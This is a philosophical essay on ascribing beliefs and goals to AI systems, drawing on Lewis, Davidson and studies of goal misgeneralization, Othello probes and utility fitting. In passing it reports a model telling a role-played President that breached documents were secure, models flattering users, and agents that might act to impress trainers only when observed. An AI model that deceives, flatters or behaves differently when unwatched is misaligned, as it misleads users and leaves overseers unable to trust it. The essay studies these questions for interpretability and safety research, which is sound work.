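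Chalmers thinks that interpreting a subject from complete information is closer to a real-life task for AI than it was for Lewis's Karl, because we can know nearly all the algorithmic facts about a network, including what it would do in other conditions. But Lewis's mighty knower also knows everything that follows from those facts, while engineers can run a network on only a tiny fraction of its possible inputs.

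Chalmers wants the field to produce a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, held to degree 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A list of active concepts would not be enough, because if the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Similarly, a system that represents a war may believe that one has started or may have war as its goal. To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, Chalmers allows "generalized" attitudes that even a thermostat can have, since it represents the room's current temperature and has a target temperature as its goal.

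Most theories of what gives inner states their content rely on two principles, which Chalmers calls information and use. Under the information principle, a state represents cats if, in suitable conditions, it occurs when cats are present. Under the use principle, it represents cats if it leads to behaviour directed at cats.

Both principles apply to an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a probe, a small separate program that predicts the position of the pieces from the network's activations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) reports that the probe was wrong about only 1.7 per cent of squares. When the researchers changed the activations to indicate a white piece instead of a black one, the network's next moves suited the altered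 board.

To train the probe, the researchers needed the correct position for each list of moves, which they could work out by following the game. Nobody has comparable answers for goals, and Chalmers doubts that probing extends to them without independent information about the system's goals. The information principle also seems unsuited to goals. Mary's desire for soup may be strongest before any soup arrives, so a state that occurred only when soup was present would be a poor candidate for her desire.

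The use principle is more promising. In its classic form, a system wants whatever its actions would bring about if its beliefs were true. But this is a version of the requirement that beliefs and desires fit behavior, and Lewis proved that perverse beliefs and desires can fit as well as ordinary ones. Chalmers accepts that use-based theories often leave content indeterminate.

Goals are still difficult to ascribe when researchers can change a network's activations. Researchers found a pattern of activity in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that occurred with text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, Claude kept writing about the bridge. It does not follow that Claude wanted to, just as it does not follow that a person with hiccups wants to hiccup. Chalmers makes a similar point about a pattern that occurs when the model flatters someone. The model could flatter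 people without having flattery as a goal, or even having the concept of flattery.

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, and some of this text may state a goal in plain English. Chalmers warns that such reasoning often misdescribes the process that produced the answer. Even when the reasoning is accurate, an interpreter has to say what the words mean for the model, as with Mary's remark that she wanted mushroom soup.

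### Whether language models want anything

A language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and its developers usually train it further to give answers that people rate highly. Interpretationists disagree about whether the trained model has desires.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give the interpretationist case for ascribing beliefs and desires to language models. On this view, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They judge an explanation by whether its predictions are accurate, whether they are easy to derive, and whether they cover many circumstances that we can specify independently. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground gives us no way to predict when it will want to. Mary's desire for coffee,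 by contrast, helps us predict that she will want less after three cups and more tomorrow.

If we tell a language model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask what Lu is like, it may answer that Lu teaches students and reads French. We could in principle explain this answer by the model's weights and training data, but it is far easier to suppose that the model believes Lu is a professor and knows what professors do. Lederman and Mahowald add that models can invent names, such as "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone with it, so anyone who denies that models have intentions needs another theory of names.

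These examples are better evidence that models have beliefs than that they have goals. A model that invents a name because somebody asked for one may intend to refer to Robespierre, but we learn little about what it wants for its own sake. Lederman and Mahowald also accept that if a model gave radically inconsistent answers to every question, the hypothesis that it has beliefs would explain nothing.

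There is a stronger case for ascribing goals to programs that combine a language model with a memory and the ability to act. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe simulated characters in a town called Smallville. One character, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans. All those conversations would be hard to explain without mentioning the party, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents have desires on every viable interpretationist theory.

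In this example, the programmers wrote the goal in English in a file. Opponents of Lewis thought of a desire as a sentence in the head, and this system contains such a sentence. The sentence still needs interpreting, because it counts as a desire for a party only if the rest of the program uses it in the right way. The many invitations are good evidence that it does.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about language models and find the evidence inconclusive. They are impressed that coding agents divide a task into steps, test their work and revise the plan when it fails. But they point out that the user sets the agent's goal and that each session begins without memories of earlier ones. The agent's behavior also depends on its training, hidden instructions and the user's requests, with no clear order of priority among them.

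The worry about who sets the goal seems the weakest of these. A courier wants to deliver the parcel even though her employer chose the address, and what she wants for its own sake is a separate question. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat, because slightly rewording a request can greatly change what a model does. They suggest two replies. Each session may produce a new agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write poetry. Or the model may have one stable goal throughout, such as pleasing the user, and often write things it doesn't believe.

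### Two unknowns at once

The difficulty of choosing between such replies also makes a practical task harder. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) wanted clear examples of models deceiving people, to test proposed detectors. To label an example, a researcher has to know the model's beliefs and goals. We can usually assume that an animal has some goals, such as finding food and escaping predators, and work out its beliefs from its behaviour. But we are unsure of both the beliefs and the goals of language models, so their behaviour greatly underdetermines the interpretation.

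In one test, the instructions describe the model as a secret service agent guarding documents after an embarrassing security breach. The President asks whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure, but surrounded the answer with descriptions of its rigid posture and steady voice. It may have wanted to deceive a President it believed was real, or it may have believed that a user had asked for a scene from a thriller and wanted to write a good one. These interpretations ascribe different beliefs and goals to the model, but predict the same answer.

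Neither goal is gerrymandered, so eligibility is little help in choosing between them. There is some evidence for the thriller. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written instructions from this collection of tests, it often named AI safety researchers, which it seldom did for instructions from real users. When they told Gemini to stop role-playing, it nearly always described itself as Gemini again. But when they told it at the outset that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they had difficulty getting it to abandon the claim. Smith and colleagues think those instructions may have changed what Gemini believed about itself. An interpreter therefore cannot assume that a model's beliefs in one conversation carry over to the next.

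### The coin at the end of the level

A game-playing agent makes a simpler test, because we know its whole training history and what its designers wanted. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

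The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its reward measured.

Later work confirmed the result. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels reached the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels. An agent that cycled through rightward moves and jumps reached it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin often lay in its path. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the small difference. In one level, the trained agent jumped repeatedly against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

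Consider three goals an interpreter might have ascribed to the agent at the end of training. The third imitates Goodman's "grue":

| Goal | Coin at the right-hand end, before 2100 | Coin in the middle, before 2100 | Coin in the middle, after 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | gets it | goes to the coin | goes to the coin |
| Go right | gets it on the way | may pass the coin | may pass the coin |
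| Get the coin until 2100, then avoid it | gets it | goes to the coin | avoids the coin |

All three goals fit what the agent did in training. Lewis's requirement of fit is stricter, because it also covers what the agent would do on levels it never meets. The finished weights already determined how the agent would respond to a coin in the middle of a level, although nobody had checked.

Eligibility counts against the goal that changes in 2100, because its definition contains the definition of getting the coin and adds a date and a reversal. The principle of humanity also counts against it, since nothing in the agent's history gives it a reason to care about the date. An interpreter would learn nothing more by waiting until 2100, because the agent chooses its moves from the picture on the screen, which does not show the year, and so will respond to the same picture in the same way in 2101.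 A defender of this goal could still say that the agent always believes 2100 has not yet come.

Eligibility is much less help in choosing between getting the coin and going right. Both the coin and the direction are features of a simulated world in a computer's memory, and nobody knows how long the physical definition of either goal would be. Going right seems simpler to define, since it involves only a direction, while a coin has a shape, a colour and a role in the game. But even if going right is more natural, it is equally so in every version of the experiment. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when just 2 per cent of training levels had a randomly placed coin. An interpreter who relied on naturalness would have the same reason to say that these agents wanted to go right, and could correct the mistake only by checking that goal against their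 behaviour.

The principle of humanity might even mislead an interpreter here. A person has little reason to want to go right for its own sake, and collecting coins is a familiar aim in games. Someone who had seen only the training levels would therefore probably ascribe the goal the designers intended. Relying on a shared human standard could make a designer overconfident, just as it could make us misread an alien that lays out shells.

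Langosco and colleagues found a clearer example of goals that are about equally eligible. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Yellow things and lines both seem fairly natural groups. If anything, naturalness counts against the intended goal, because "yellow line" combines two conditions and so takes longer to define than either one alone.

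### What new tests can settle

We learn far more from moving the coin than from thinking further about naturalness, because moving it separates going right from getting the coin, if we assume that the agent recognises coins. But a defender of the intended goal could say that the agent wants the coin and falsely believes, for example, that the thing in the middle is not a real coin. Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent might fail to recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place. The defender's explanation is of the same kind as the mud explanation, except that both the goal and the mistake are now quite ordinary.

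We could tell a person about his mistake and see whether he turned back, but this agent can't understand what we tell it. It also has no history of caring about coins separately from the end of the level, so the principle of humanity gives us only a weak reason to ascribe a false belief to it. There may be no fact about whether such a simple system has the wrong goal or a false belief, although it is determinate that it will run past the coin. A language model can respond to new information, so correcting its beliefs is a more useful test of its goals.

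Tests can also distinguish between possible unintended goals. Langosco and colleagues asked whether the agent was trying to go right or to reach the wall at the end. They built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through, and it went through all 114 times it reached one. In another game, they rewarded an agent for opening chests, which required keys. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, while the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although it had no use for half of them. It seemed to have learned to want keys for their own sake, though its designers had meant them only as a means of opening chests.

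A low score could also mean that an agent has lost its skill. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks for this by also measuring how well agents pursued the suspected unintended goal. In its version of the game with keys, agents could reach at most three chests on the test levels, so an agent carrying more than three keys was probably overvaluing them.

Langosco and colleagues made the comparison of goals precise for a simple grid, where the agent moves from square to square. They combined how well each goal explains the agent's path with how probable the goal was beforehand:

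P(goal, given the path) is proportional to P(path, given the goal) × P(goal)

Fit corresponds roughly to the first factor on the right, and humanity and eligibility could contribute to the second. The researchers also compared goal-directed agents with devices that follow a fixed policy. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for an agent that reliably went to the wrong square and 0.0674 for one that got stuck when its starting position changed.

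The calculation works because the researchers first listed the possible goals, each of which was to reach one of the squares. The goal of reaching the corner until 2100 was not on the list, so nobody had to reject it. Langosco and colleagues admit that sensible starting probabilities for goals are generally hard to choose, and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in complex settings. Lewis would add that the probabilities express an investigator's uncertainty, whereas he wanted the constraints to determine which goal the agent has.

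Broader training can change the goal itself, leaving less ambiguity about which goal to ascribe. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could later find it wherever it was placed. But designers can vary only the features they think of, and they may overlook some that always accompany the one they want the agent to pursue.

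### What internal evidence adds

Looking inside a system can show what it will do in cases nobody has tried. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) includes an experiment with an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a series of simple tests that a person can read. In training, the agent had to avoid lava and reach a square that was always in the top right corner. It solved that task without learning to look for the square elsewhere. If no test in such a tree depends on where the square is, we can tell without running the agent that moving the square will not change its route.

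We cannot yet read most large networks in this way, and the name of a network's part may be misleading. Langosco and colleagues' agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, and it had two parts. The actor chose its moves, and the critic estimated how much reward would follow, which helped to train the actor. Someone looking for the agent's desires might start with the critic. But the critic's estimates were highest just to the left of the end wall, and in a test with 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The actor kept going right even when it could pass through the wall, so its behaviour matched neither the designers' reward nor the critic's estimates.

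Under the use principle, the critic's estimates are poor candidates for the finished agent's goals, because the agent does not use them to choose moves. They are still useful evidence, since they show that the critic had not learned to assign value to the coin either.

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that researchers cannot identify beliefs or desires by examining inner states alone. It borrows an example from neuroscience about fish that sense their surroundings with electric fields. Scientists studied how the fish responded to signals covering their whole bodies. They learned only by watching the fish hunt that these signals mostly came from other fish, while prey produced narrower ones. This led them to discover a separate mechanism for filtering the signals from prey.

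Friedman and Duede raise the same concern about desire. On one theory they discuss, a creature that desires something tends, among other things, to act to get it, notice information about it and take pleasure when it seems to be true. To find out whether a language model has enough of these tendencies, we would have to vary its instructions, tools and earlier conversation, and observe what it does. They also warn that researchers may find only the concepts they look for. In the work on Othello, probes gave very different results when researchers classified pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

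This is a good argument against relying on probes alone. But even with both kinds of evidence, an interpreter would still need a constraint like humanity or eligibility to exclude perverse interpretations like those in Lewis's proof.

### Consistent choices

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the choices of 23 language models fit a utility function. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented the outcomes in pairs and asked each model to choose the one it preferred, answering only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

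They then looked for utilities that would predict the answers. Because models sometimes answered the same question differently, each outcome x had an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much the utility varies:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

The function Φ uses the bell curve to turn any number into a probability. Suppose a parrot has an average utility of 2 for some model and a goldfish has 1, and both variances are 0.5. The fraction is then 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time.

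Larger models were more consistent. In the largest, preferences were circular in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choices. The fitted utilities also predicted comparisons that the researchers had held back. The value a large model gave to a gamble was usually close to the average value of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. When models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Simple probes could predict the utilities from the models' activations.

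These results are much more informative than the claim that a stone maximises utility by rolling downhill. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to some of the models' choices and used them to predict others, so the predictions could have been wrong. The results count against the view that every answer is an isolated imitation of something in the training data.

But the researchers supplied the descriptions of the outcomes, and the utilities attach to those descriptions. Davidson's interpreter had similar evidence about Ona. He knew which sentences she preferred to be true, but he still had to find out what they meant. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers implied an exchange rate of roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life. The model may care more about Japanese lives, or it may want to give the answer it expects its trainers to reward, or it may be answering as it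 thinks a certain kind of character would. Any of these goals could produce perfectly consistent choices.

The instability that worries Goldstein and Levinstein also matters here, because a model whose answers are consistent in one format may answer differently in another. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny preferring one country's people when asked directly. Anyone who dismisses this denial as insincere is already assuming which of the model's answers express its real goals.

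A better test would have the model act, for example by dividing a limited supply of medicine between two hospitals. If it had good evidence that the patients were real, its actions would be stronger evidence of how much it valued their lives. Smith and colleagues similarly suggest studying models that use tools, since their actions can contradict what they write. Even then, an agent that wanted to impress its trainers might divide the medicine in the same way as one that wanted to save lives, unless it believed that its trainers would never find out.

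### What kind of thing has the goals

By 1983 Lewis interpreted a person's inner states by the role they typically play in the person's kind. He did not say how this applies to a trained network, so any answer has to extend his theory. For a language model, the kind might be all copies of one trained network or a whole family of models. Or the subject of interpretation might instead be the character the model is playing.

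The copies of one network are the closest match to Lewis's example of a mass-produced calculator. Thousands of copies with the same weights can run at once, and the same pattern of activations can occur in many of them. We could ask what role that pattern usually plays across all the conversations in which it could occur. If it usually leads the model to do whatever the user has asked, we might call it a desire to follow instructions. In a conversation about chess, that desire and the belief that the user wants a good game would explain why the model tries to win, so we would not need to ascribe a new basic goal for every request.

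A family of models seems too broad to be the kind in Lewis's method, which needs a state that members of the kind have in common. Langosco and colleagues trained agents of the same design with and without levels that put the coin in a random place, and the agents pursued different things. Even two networks with the same design and training might use different internal states for the same purpose, since studies of convergence between networks found more agreement on broad categories than on details.

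A character's goals can help us predict what a model writes without being the model's own goals, even when the model plays the character for a whole conversation. The secret service agent in Smith and colleagues' test wants to hide the breach, and we can predict much of the text from that. Similarly, we can predict what an actor playing Macbeth will say from Macbeth's ambition, without supposing that the actor wants to be king. We know what the actor wants partly from his life offstage. A language model has nothing quite like this, because its developers trained it to adopt even its usual manner as a helpful assistant. The same character can also appear in two models with no inner states in common, so Dennett's view, which is based on patterns in behaviour, suits characters better than Lewis's does.

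The network therefore seems the best choice for a follower of Lewis, although it leaves a version of the coin problem. Following instructions, pleasing the user and getting high ratings lead to much the same behavior in ordinary conversations. All three are ordinary goals with short descriptions, so eligibility gives us little reason to prefer one. To tell them apart, we would need cases where a user asks for honest criticism but would be happier with praise, or where the rater is unlikely to notice a mistake.

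Lewis's appeal to typical roles is also awkward when a model behaves well in nearly every conversation but badly after one rare prompt. If the same inner state causes the behavior each time, Lewis could interpret it by its usual role and treat the bad conversation as an exception, like the defective calculator. That might be the correct account of the model's goals, but an engineer deciding whether to release the model would need to know about the exception.
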